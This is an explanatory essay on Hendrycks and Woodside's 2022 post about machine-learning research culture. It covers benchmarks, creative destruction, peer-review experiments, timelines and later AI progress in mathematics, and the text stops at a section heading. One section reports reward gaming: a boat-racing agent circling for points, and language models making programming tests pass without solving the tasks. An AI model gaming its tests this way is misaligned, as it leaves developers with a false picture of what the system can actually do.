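# "A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field": Hendrycks and Woodside on research culture and AI safety

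## The post and the research field it describes

"A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field" is a long essay about what machine learning (ML) researchers study, where they publish, how they make progress and what earns them influence. ML is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and nearly all current artificial intelligence comes from it. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside posted the essay on 9 May 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI, and also shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote it for readers who worry about existential risk from AI (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) but who know the ML field only from outside.

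Hendrycks was then in the final year of a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. By his own account, he went into AI to reduce existential risk and spent one week on general capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do as distinct from how safe they are. That week he came up with GELU, a small mathematical function now common in language models, and its success gave him the freedom to work on safety. Woodside was a third-year undergraduate in computer science at Yale, on leave to work with Hendrycks. In *ML Safety*, the notice for a later talk, Hendrycks reports that he finished the doctorate and became director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to *Thomas Woodside*, a staff profile at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Woodside did safety research at Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety before joining CSET as a fellow.

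The essay's citation counts come from public data, but its remarks on what researchers think of safety come mainly from Hendrycks's years in the field. Woodside, who comments on LessWrong as ThomasW, acknowledged this when a reader challenged one of these remarks.

### The sequence it belongs to

The essay is the second post in the sequence *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which is also Hendrycks and Woodside's name for their approach to safety research. They offered it as a complement to existing approaches, and their introductory post gave it three pillars. First, safety researchers should adopt the working habits that have made the ML community good at technical problems, such as breaking a distant goal into small empirical problems and measuring each contribution objectively. Second, they should minimise "capabilities externalities" by not making AI more capable in general as a side effect of safety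 work, and should show by measurement that they have not. Third, they should attend to incentives, regulation and safety culture (the shared attitude towards safety within an organisation or field), because, in the writers' view, technical work alone will not prevent a catastrophe.

Hendrycks and Woodside published five posts:

1. *Introduction to Pragmatic AI Safety*, with the three pillars and a plan of the sequence.
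2. *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, which went up twelve minutes after the introduction.
3. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, on what the study of complex systems can teach anyone trying to steer a research field.
4. *Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities* (30 May 2022), on how to choose research directions.
5. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (10 June 2022), a catalogue of problems, "x-risk" being short for existential risk.

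The introduction also promised a sixth post, with tips on doing good research and navigating the research landscape. That post seems never to have appeared, as the page for *Pragmatic AI Safety* still listed only five in April 2025, almost three years later.

Hendrycks and Woodside wrote the sequence for people who already take existential risk seriously, which partly explains its frankness about everyone else. In the fifth post, they say that Hendrycks and three co-authors had already covered many of the same problems in a 2021 paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. That paper was for academics, many of whom, they thought, would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The second post describes those academics to people who hope to influence them.

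An early LessWrong commenter complained that the post suggested no actions, despite belonging to a supposedly pragmatic sequence, and asked how knowing about, say, the turnover of PhD students would help anyone persuade the field to care about safety. Woodside, in a reply Hendrycks had not reviewed, said that safety techniques came later in the sequence and that this post was about how the field gains knowledge. He argued that because far more people have worked on capabilities than on safety, the record of capabilities research is the best available evidence of which methods work for shaping ML systems. Elsewhere he gave a more modest motive for the whole sequence, which was to state its ideas clearly enough that critics would have something specific to attack. The commenter was largely right about this post, the second in the sequence, since it is mostly description and most of the strategy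 is in the third and fourth posts.

### How the field publishes

Much of the post's argument depends on a few common ML terms. A metric is a number that measures how well a system does on a task, such as the percentage of photographs it labels correctly. Hendrycks and Woodside think that almost everything in ML starts from a good metric. A benchmark fixes the task, the data and the metric so that people using different methods can compare results. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* treats benchmarks as metrics formalised for a research community. A citation is one paper's reference to another, and a paper's citation count is the standard rough measure of its influence.

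In ML, conference papers are the main form of publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk advertises work that will later come out in a journal. Researchers submit a finished paper by a fixed deadline, other researchers review it anonymously, and the organisers accept or reject it some months later. Hendrycks and Woodside say that, apart from a few showy industry papers in *Nature*, all the most important ML papers appear at a small number of conferences. ML journals have little impact, as do papers that appear only at workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference.

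They report this arrangement without explaining it. The usual explanation is that conferences are faster, because they must decide by a fixed date. A journal may send a manuscript back for several rounds of revision over a year or more, by which time someone else may well have beaten the result.

Even conferences are too slow for people at the front of the field, who rely on preprints. A preprint is a version of a paper that its writers put online themselves, usually before it has been peer reviewed. Nearly all ML researchers use the same preprint server, arXiv, and the official version of a paper typically follows several months later. Nobody can read all the preprints, and according to the post, many researchers in 2022 relied on word of mouth and Twitter to find the important ones.

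Machine learning conferences are large. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of paper abstracts, counts 2,871 papers in 2025 at the main computer vision conference and 4,494 in 2024 at NeurIPS, the best-known general conference.

### How large the subfields were in 2022

Hendrycks and Woodside counted citations to the papers of each major conference to show outsiders how researchers are spread across the field. They used public data from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and distinguished three areas: computer vision, which deals with images and video; natural language processing (NLP), which deals with text; and robotics combined with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the outcomes of its actions.

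| Conference | Subject | Citations in the 2022 post |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR (Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) | Vision | The most of any ML conference |
| NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | All kinds of ML | With CVPR, the top four |
| ACL (Association for Computational Linguistics) | Language | About a fifth of CVPR's |
| ICRA (Robotics and Automation) | Robotics and reinforcement learning | Slightly more than half of ACL's |

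The main robotics conference therefore had roughly a tenth of the citations of the main vision conference. Language research was gaining ground, and papers from ACL's 2020 meeting had a third to a half as many citations as CVPR papers from that year. This comparison is slightly unreliable because a second big language conference and a second big vision conference were not held in 2020. Hendrycks and Woodside connect the gain with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that other researchers could easily adapt to their own tasks. They wrote that robotics and reinforcement learning had not gained ground.

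Hendrycks and Woodside call citations a rough measure of a subfield's size and say their data is approximate. In their figures, the robotics conferences ICRA and IROS publish as many papers as CVPR, so robotics looks about as large as vision by number of papers but tiny by citations. Citations measure how much other people use the work, which is arguably the right thing to measure for someone who wants to influence the field. But they also depend on how many references papers in an area usually include and how many colleagues are around to cite the work. They are a poor guide to how many people work in a subfield or how much money goes into it.

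A bigger difficulty with using conferences to measure subfields is that researchers also publish elsewhere. Language researchers, for example, increasingly publish at the general ML conferences. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), the ACL family's share of active language researchers' papers fell from about 80% in 2015 to 2020 to 63% by 2025, while the general ML conferences' share rose from about 4% to 31%. This shift was only beginning in 2022, so it probably distorts the post's figures for language only slightly. Anyone repeating the exercise today would miss a large part of the subfield by looking only at ACL.

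For reinforcement learning the distortion may be worse, because ICRA is a robotics conference and much of the research on learning from rewards has little to do with robots. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 138 reinforcement learning papers at five conferences in 2017 and about 1,202 in 2025, of which 505 were at NeurIPS and 326 at ICLR. The conferences also grew a great deal over those years, so the subfield's share of papers cannot have risen ninefold, and part of the increase came after the post. Still, a steady increase of this size, most of it at general conferences, is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning had gained no ground, which is safer if limited to robotics.

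### Microcosms, and why so many people studied ImageNet

Hendrycks and Woodside explain why vision was the largest subfield by calling it a microcosm, a simpler problem that resembles a harder one closely enough for lessons to carry over. They give the example of someone who wants to reduce a racing bicycle's air resistance on real roads and might begin in a wind tunnel, which leaves out most road conditions but keeps enough of the airflow to be informative. Simplification can go too far. They mention certain gridworlds, toy environments in which a program moves around a board of squares, which leave out so much that a researcher may learn little about anything else from success on them.

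Hendrycks and Woodside say that most research studies microcosms, and in the introductory post they put this first among the ML practices that safety researchers should copy. The microcosm they examine most closely in the second post is ImageNet, a large and by then old collection of photographs, each labeled with what it shows. A system's score is how often it picks the right label. They say that the thousands of researchers who spent years on this seemingly narrow task were not especially interested in telling cats apart.

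What interested them was representation learning. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind modern ML, passes its input through many layers of calculation, and each layer re-describes the input in terms that the next one can use. Early layers in an image model might register edges, and later ones shapes or objects. These internal descriptions are representations, and good ones serve for many tasks besides the one the network trained on. The post's evidence that ImageNet was a good microcosm is of two kinds:

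- Performance on ImageNet predicted performance on other vision tasks, among them finding the objects in a picture and dividing a picture into regions.
- Many standard parts of deep learning came out of work on image classification, and some of them worked elsewhere. Residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, also helped with text and speech.

Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that methods transfer in this way partly because different kinds of natural data have similar statistical properties. They do not extend the claim to all of vision, since work on estimating depth from a picture, for example, does not necessarily reveal much about representations in general. They give a similar explanation for language, with images standing in for continuous signals, which vary smoothly, and text for discrete ones, which come in separate units such as words.

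Two other factors contributed to the size of the vision field. Many industries have a use for vision, so there was money for research. Academics could also improve image classification with new ideas, because several vision methods of the time did not reliably get better with more data or computing power. A competent researcher with good taste and enough time to tinker could still find an improvement. In language, a larger share of progress came from making models bigger, which is less interesting work and out of reach for most university groups.

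These reasons are plausible, but they weaken the inference from popularity to scientific value. Money and publishable ideas would have kept researchers working on ImageNet even if it had been a mediocre microcosm. The methods that transferred from it to other areas are a better argument for its value. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that methods were also moving in the other direction by 2022, when vision researchers were adopting the transformer, a network design from language research.

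### Vision and language since 2022

Language has since gained a great deal on vision, though vision has not shrunk. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) ranks the thousand most prominent terms in computer science in 2015 and 2025. "Computer vision" barely moved, from 32nd to 36th. "Natural language processing" rose from 264th to 74th, and "large language models", which was not on the 2015 list, ranked 21st. Term ranks are an even cruder measure than citations, and growth rates give a different impression. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on each topic in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024, and seven of the ten fastest-growing topics belong to vision.

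The two subfields also overlap more than they used to. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, CVPR papers on models that handle both images and text rose from almost none in 2020 to about 70 in 2025. That is under 3% of the conference, whereas *Vision Language Models* describes a large fraction of recent papers at CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS as organised around training on both images and text, general-purpose reasoning or generation, and efficiency. The estimates probably differ because the first covers one narrow topic at CVPR and the second covers several broad themes. Hendrycks and Woodside noticed the convergence in 2022, when it was just starting.

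Hendrycks and Woodside's account of what draws academics to a subfield has held up less well. If researchers avoid areas where progress comes from scale, language research should have stayed comparatively small outside the big companies, but it did not. The post's remark about BERT suggests a likely reason. Once a company has paid to train a large model and released it, a university group can study or adapt it at modest cost, so there is again room to make progress through ideas.

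## How the field makes progress: metrics, experiment and the replacement of old methods

Hendrycks and Woodside begin the post with how ML makes progress, and they put measurement first. Researchers start with a vague goal, such as getting computers to understand pictures. Someone turns the goal into a metric, usually through a microcosm like ImageNet, and researchers can then detect improvements as small as half a point. Groups with different methods compete on the same data and copy whatever works best. Most gains are small, but they add up over the years.

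Finding the goal can take much longer than the competition that follows. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that artists often raise an idea first, philosophers then make it more precise, and scientists finally work on it step by step. They apply this to the idea that AI could be dangerous, which they trace from the golem of Jewish folklore through *Terminator* to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 work on existential risk.

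All this depends on a score that anyone can compute cheaply, so Hendrycks and Woodside distrust metrics that rely on human judges. Paying people costs far more than running a program, and university researchers often need an ethics board's approval first. Waiting for judgments also slows each round of trial and error. Finally, judges are inconsistent, which can hide a small gain. There is good evidence for this last point in language research, where *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* finds that the most common design for a human rating study is too small to detect the differences researchers usually look for.

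*Devising ML Metrics*, which Woodside helped to draft in 2022, contains the Center for AI Safety's advice on building a benchmark. Its main rules are these:

- The test set should be large enough to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which usually takes at least a few thousand examples.
- There should be one headline number, even if the test has many parts, because researchers will not want to report or remember eight.
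- The score should have a clear floor and ceiling, with the results of random guessing and of people for comparison.
- Current models should do badly. If they already score 90%, researchers will assume that little is left to do.

The Center adds that these qualities multiply, so one poor quality, such as clumsy software, can leave an otherwise good benchmark unused. Most of the advice is about getting busy people to adopt the benchmark, and only the first rule is mainly statistical.

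### Why a few thousand questions

A model's accuracy on a test depends partly on which questions the test happens to include. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a one-point gain on such a test could easily be due to chance.

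Comparing two models is harder, because both scores are uncertain. If the models answer separate sets of questions, the two errors combine. If they answer the same questions, much of the random error cancels out, and the difference in scores depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose only the new model is right on 3% of the questions, and only the old one is right on 2%. The new model then scores one percentage point higher, and the standard errors of that difference are as follows.

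| Questions | One score of 70% | Gap, separate questions | Gap, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 6.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

By convention, researchers trust a gap between two models only if it is at least about twice its standard error. A one-point gap meets that standard with 2,000 questions if both models answer the same ones, and with nearly 17,000 if they answer separate ones. An 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain takes about 3,900 shared questions. The "few thousand" rule therefore works for models that mostly agree, as successive versions of one method tend to. If the models disagreed on a fifth of the shared questions, meeting the standard would take about 8,000.

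Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for such comparisons, and Miller's employer, the AI company Anthropic, recommends analysing paired differences this way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the standard method for benchmarks with thousands of examples but warn that it fails on much smaller ones.

According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy figure per model and call the higher one better. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model's score can change between runs by more than the lead its developers claim. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists two further sources of variation, hardware and the use of AI models as judges.

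If researchers are this careless, it is a little surprising that the competition has worked at all. Moritz Hardt partly explains this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, arguing that model rankings hold up across datasets much better than scores do. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the better model on ImageNet is usually better elsewhere too. Researchers even built ImageNot, a noisy web dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

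Hardt thinks this stability has weakened with language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model saw in training, so a worse model may score higher just because it was trained for the test. Benchmarks also now average many tasks into a single number, as the Center for AI Safety recommends, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. The Center also recommends that benchmarks include many sources of variability, but Hardt argues that a greater variety of tasks makes an aggregate ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. The Center's guide understates the conflict between these two recommendations.

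The objection to human judges has also become harder to act on, because there is still no good substitute for them in open-ended work at the frontier. AI judges are cheap and fast, but they favour their own output. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### Engineering or applied mathematics

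Good metrics favour methods that work, and Hendrycks and Woodside argue that in deep learning these have seldom come from mathematical theory. Their main evidence is the history of computer vision. In the 1980s, researchers treated vision as applied mathematics, using geometry, probability and control theory. By the 1990s they had largely completed the geometric analysis but still could not get a computer to recognise ordinary objects reliably. Progress came from statistical learning, and then in the 2010s from deep learning with large datasets and much more computing power. Many very able people had spent years on the wrong kind of solution. In the post's example, someone who wants a robot to deliver mail should not begin with differential geometry.

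Hendrycks and Woodside classified deep learning as mostly engineering science, in which people invent things by tinkering and a theory often follows later. Its methods are often not obvious even in hindsight. Nobody had a settled explanation of why residual connections help, and rules of thumb stopped working within a few years. They concluded that running an experiment is nearly always quicker than trying to reason out its result. They also warned that, because the field is so unpredictable, nobody should spend years advancing capabilities in the hope of a particular safety benefit.

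A later example fits the pattern well, though one subfield's history cannot show that theory will always fail. The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads a Cambridge group that tried to make computers prove theorems by first understanding how people do it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) concedes that language models now prove interesting theorems without any such insight. He says the group had to swallow the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's term for how general methods that exploit computing power repeatedly beat methods built on human understanding.

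Theory has nevertheless done somewhat better since 2022 than the post suggested it would. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), theorists arguing for their own field in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, admit that theory still plays little role in daily practice. One of their best counterexamples concerns settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far a network changes at each training step. Engineers find good values by trial and error, but they cannot afford many trials on a very large model. Theorists studied what happens as a network's layers grow infinitely wide, and found that the scale of the output weights determines whether the network's internal representations keep changing during training or barely move. The resulting scaling rules let engineers tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. Simon and colleagues also mention scaling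 laws, which guide how developers divide a computing budget, although these began as regularities in experimental data. The post counted the steady improvement of larger transformers as an exception to its pessimism.

### What theory is for

Morgan Rogers, the LessWrong commenter who complained that the post lacked advice, objected more fundamentally to its treatment of theory. In Rogers's view, learned systems beat theory-led ones on capabilities, but that success does not show what safety needs. Researchers can use a benchmark to check whether a change improves the score. People worried about safety also want to know about dangers that no benchmark covers, and for that they need to understand why a method works. Rogers thought theorists should take up questions like the one the post left unanswered about residual connections.

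Woodside agreed that a usable theory would give firmer assurance than trial and error. But deep learning had produced hardly any usable theory despite a great deal of effort, so he did not expect it to produce one for safety. He accepted that anyone convinced that iterative engineering could never make AI safe should work on theory anyway, but he did not share that conviction.

Rogers replied that theory had already proved useful, since failures first identified through theoretical arguments had later appeared in real systems. Theory-led methods had also shaped ML for decades before learned methods outperformed them. Rogers added that safe systems might have to give up some performance to be understandable, much as systems go without useful data because of privacy rules, and that plenty of people were already doing iterative engineering.

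The two were partly talking about different things. Woodside specified that he meant theory as mathematical proofs, whereas the failures Rogers described can be predicted from a much looser argument about what a system has an incentive to do. Such an argument can be right about a danger without helping anyone build a better network. Woodside's scepticism about proofs has held up fairly well. Even the theory that Simon and colleagues hope for aims to predict average behaviour accurately, and doesn't offer the worst-case guarantees that would make theory so attractive for safety. But Rogers was right that theory's record on capabilities is weak evidence about its ability to warn of dangers, because people trying to raise a score had little reason to look for warnings.

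### Creative destruction

When researchers judge methods by experiment, a better method can make years of research worthless. Hendrycks and Woodside call this creative destruction, a term from economics, and call the largest episodes "tsunamis". AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, replaced most earlier methods in computer vision. BERT did the same in language processing, and deep learning did so in speech recognition. The new methods often worked better with less effort.

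Hendrycks and Woodside ask the reader to imagine someone in the late 2000s who cared about AI safety. Almost no algorithm that person could have devised would be useful in 2022. A good dataset might still be useful, and a decade of recruiting would have helped too, since more safety researchers in 2009 would have meant more professors and students later. Hendrycks and Woodside infer that datasets, research communities and safety culture survive when new methods sweep through the field, while techniques usually do not, so safety researchers should build up the field even when they expect their own methods to become obsolete.

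The advice is sensible, but the division is too neat. ImageNet did outlast the methods that researchers first tried on it, but a dataset can also lose its value once models solve it. Some techniques also last a long time, such as residual connections, which transformers still use. The post argues elsewhere that most leading researchers of the previous era could not transfer their skills to deep learning, so the institution and its recruits presumably last longer than the expertise.

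### Reinforcement learning and reward gaming

Hendrycks and Woodside thought that reinforcement learning might be the next method to be replaced. It needed careful tuning to get reasonable results, and it often relied on the kind of simplifying assumptions that other subfields had abandoned, such as that the current situation contains everything relevant about the past. Large models had not yet transformed it as they had language and vision. Safety methods designed around reinforcement learning could become obsolete along with it, so they considered deep learning a less risky choice for safety research.

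The transformation came, but reinforcement learning became more important. Developers now train a large model on text first and then use rewards to improve its answers, so it does not have to learn everything by trial and error. The post had reported a similar idea, popular at Meta and Google Brain, that reinforcement learning was inefficient because it started without prior knowledge. Supporters of that idea were wrong to expect that systems would rely much less on explicit learning from rewards. A safety researcher who had to choose between deep learning and reinforcement learning in 2022 would have seen the two largely merge within a few years.

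One of the oldest worries in reinforcement learning is that a system will game its reward, scoring well without doing what its designers wanted. This problem has persisted through the change in methods. In 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In 2025, OpenAI described the same problem in language models, which have very little technology in common with the boat program. While training on programming tasks, the models found ways to make the tests pass without solving the task.

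The worry survived because it concerns the gap between a score and its purpose, which exists whatever algorithm is used to raise the score. Researchers exploit much the same gap when they take advantage of a quirk in a benchmark. A remedy designed for one game-playing program may well be obsolete, as Hendrycks and Woodside feared, but well-described problems should count among the things that last when new methods replace old ones. This supports Rogers's point about the value of conceptual arguments.

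### Mathematics as a route to self-improvement

The post also collects other people's ideas about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. One idea is to get there through mathematics and programming. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a computer can do it, so a system could attempt many proofs, learn from the ones that pass and move on to harder problems without human marking. Christian Szegedy, who then led research on ML for mathematics at Google, argued for starting with autoformalisation, which means translating ordinary mathematical writing into a form that a computer can check. The computer scientist David McAllester compared the idea with AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. Self-play worked because the rules of a game allow perfect simulation, and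 mathematics offers something similar.

AI has since made extraordinary progress in mathematics. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change to about the middle of May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a map given by polynomials can be reversed. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and announced the solution on 8 September (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean,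 a language for computer-checkable proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers.

It is less clear how far this supports the bootstrapping idea. The abstract of Princeton University's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* lists the expected ingredients, including reinforcement learning, synthetic data and formal checking. AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, but Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, thinks a key ingredient is that the models have absorbed all past work in mathematics, which no human can do.

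Success in mathematics also does not have to spread quickly to other work. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a hypothetical world in which an AI needs only hours to find a formal proof that would take a human mathematician ten years, while relatively little other work is automated. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the gap between clean, checkable tasks and messy real ones as one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. AI made early progress in mathematics at least partly because proof-checkers give exact results and are hard to game, an advantage that most other work lacks.

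### The forecasts of a human-level mathematician

At a 2021 workshop on AI and mathematics, three researchers estimated when an AI would match a human mathematician. Szegedy said 8 years (2029), Yoshua Bengio 10 (2031) and Gowers 20 (2041). In 2024, Szegedy moved his estimate three years earlier and predicted a superhuman AI mathematician by June 2026, according to *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判：两千年英雄史彻底落幕* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

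Whether language models have beaten mathematicians depends on what a mathematician does. In early August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models were not yet better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results. Something like that flood came two months later. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had posed to a model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all the problems it tried, and no human mathematician has a comparable record.

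AI therefore reached human level at proving theorems in 2026, three years before the earliest of the 2021 forecasts and fifteen years before the latest. Gowers was right about one important detail, that the step from olympiad problems to professional mathematics should be very quick. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, less than a year before the breakthroughs began.

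In late 2026, people still did other parts of the job. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), humans were setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that current models give the "how" without the "why". Anyone who considers choosing good questions and explaining the answers essential to being a mathematician can regard the three forecasts, which had years left to run, as still open.

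### The MMLU argument

In the post, Hendrycks and Woodside listed common arguments for both short and long timelines, or estimates of how long AGI will take, but warned that they did not necessarily believe them. One argument for a long timeline used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Hendrycks helped create, with questions on 57 subjects from law to physics. Extrapolating from existing results suggested that full marks would take about 100 times more computing power. The argument added another factor of ten because writing answers is harder than picking them and progress from scale might slow. The resulting estimate was 100 million to a billion graphics processors (the chips that train these models), costing $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

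The best models scored about 70% at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023. Leading models scored about 90% in 2024, which is close to the practical ceiling because some of the official answers are wrong. Developers had used much more computing power by then, so the factor of 100 may not have been absurd, but nobody had close to 100 million processors.

The estimate also assumed that methods would stay fixed, which is strange for a field that replaces its methods as often as the post describes. Hendrycks and Woodside made this counterargument themselves when they presented the case for shorter timelines. One language model outperformed a version of GPT-3 that had about 300 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. On a test of school arithmetic problems, having a model write out its reasoning and then taking the most common of several answers raised the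 score from 18% to 75%.

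## How the field judges papers and researchers

A benchmark score can show that one method beats another, but conference reviewers decide which papers the field publishes. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The organisers reject some papers without review, which is called desk rejection, and send each of the rest to three to five reviewers who do not know who wrote it. The reviewers separately score the paper's correctness, its interest to the community and the quality of its writing. A more senior researcher, often called an area chair, then weighs the scores and recommends a decision, considering how many papers the conference wants to accept. The big ML conferences accept about a quarter of submissions.

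Hendrycks and Woodside think this process has serious flaws. In their view, reviewers are too fond of complicated methods and of theory, and many young reviewers only look for errors. The most original ideas tend to be controversial at first, yet they have to gain support in a short discussion. Best-paper awards mean very little, and in computer vision they sometimes go to researchers who seem to need a career boost. Most of this is opinion, but the post also cites an experiment.

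### The same papers, two committees

In 2014, the chairs of NeurIPS gave about 10% of the submissions to two separate committees. According to the post, each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If both had decided at random, the figure would have been 77.5%.

Suppose two committees review the same 1,000 papers and each accepts 225. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 51 acceptances. If the second committee rejects 57% of the papers the first accepted, they agree on about 97. That is nearly twice as many as expected by chance, but still less than half of each committee's selections.

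The 57% is probably a little too high. It comes from the computer scientist Eric Price, who estimated that both committees accepted 16 of 166 papers, only one accepted 43 and neither accepted 107, as *The NIPS Experiment* (2014) reports. Such estimates assumed that the committees had the same acceptance rate as the whole conference, but they accepted slightly more. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the conference chairs Cortes and Lawrence, reports that both committees actually accepted 22 papers, only one accepted 43 and neither accepted 101. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, which in the example would leave about 113 papers in common. Because the sample was small, Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again in a rerun anywhere between 38% and 64%. Price's estimate, equivalent to about 43%,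 falls within that range.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version as chairs of NeurIPS 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. They describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, and apparently found that the process had not become more arbitrary.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
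| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same, expected by chance | 75% | 77.3% |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of all papers, but mostly because both rejected so many. Area chairs in 2021 could mark a decision as a close call, and if those cases count as agreement, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%.

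Making the conference more selective would not help. The two 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. Hendrycks and Woodside say these distinctions poorly predict long-term impact, which is unsurprising given how rarely the committees chose the same papers.

### What reviewers can recognise

Cortes and Lawrence attributed much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal view of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation left after correcting for leniency.

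Reviews may be noisier than that. If reviewers' personal views were independent, averaging three of them would cancel much of the noise, and the two committees' average scores should have correlated at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influenced one another in discussion, and their agreement inflated the model's estimate of how much the scores reflected a paper's quality.

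Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the papers' scores with their citation counts. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

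Comparing review scores with citations is slightly harsh on the reviewers. Nearly all accepted papers have fairly high scores, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. A paper accepted despite a low score presumably had something else in its favour. Reviewers also had to judge rigour, which citations may not reflect. But the result still gives reason to doubt that a high score at a top conference is a sign that a paper will matter. Oddly, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (a correlation of 0.25), perhaps because clear papers are easier to judge and to use.

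Taste explains some of the disagreement. Hendrycks and Woodside think ML researchers often care more about whether a problem is interesting than whether solving it is useful, because people who go into research tend to like novelty. Useful but boring work suffers as a result. The bias is worst in areas without good metrics, where a paper can succeed by interesting its reviewers even if it isn't very useful. They blame this for many of the field's fads, some of which last for years.

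Metrics do not fully solve the problem, because researchers can set a record on one measure while doing worse on another, or leave out a harder dataset on which their method failed, and reviewers may not notice. By the post's estimate, a paper that makes real progress on a given problem appears only once every six months to three years.

### The case for keeping review

Hendrycks and Woodside still want to keep peer review. Like democracy, they argue, it is imperfect but better than alternatives such as "trial by upvote". Authors get written comments as well as a verdict. Anonymous criticism is especially valuable in a researcher's first five years, since computer scientists rarely criticise each other's work so bluntly in person. Comments from strangers also make a subfield less parochial. People write better papers when they expect a review, and they don't submit their worst ones.

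None of these benefits requires reviewers to pick the best papers, so the experiments are not evidence against them, though the post has no data supporting them either. The experiments do undermine another use of review, judging researchers. Cortes and Lawrence warn against assessing researchers by counting their papers at top conferences, particularly early in their careers, when they have few papers over which luck can average out.

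Perfect agreement among reviewers would be the wrong goal. In *The NIPS experiment*, John Langford jokes that a conference could remove all arbitrariness by accepting every paper whose file produces a code ending in two zeros. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for those mistakes to differ, so that the same kind of paper is not rejected every time.

### Conferences under strain

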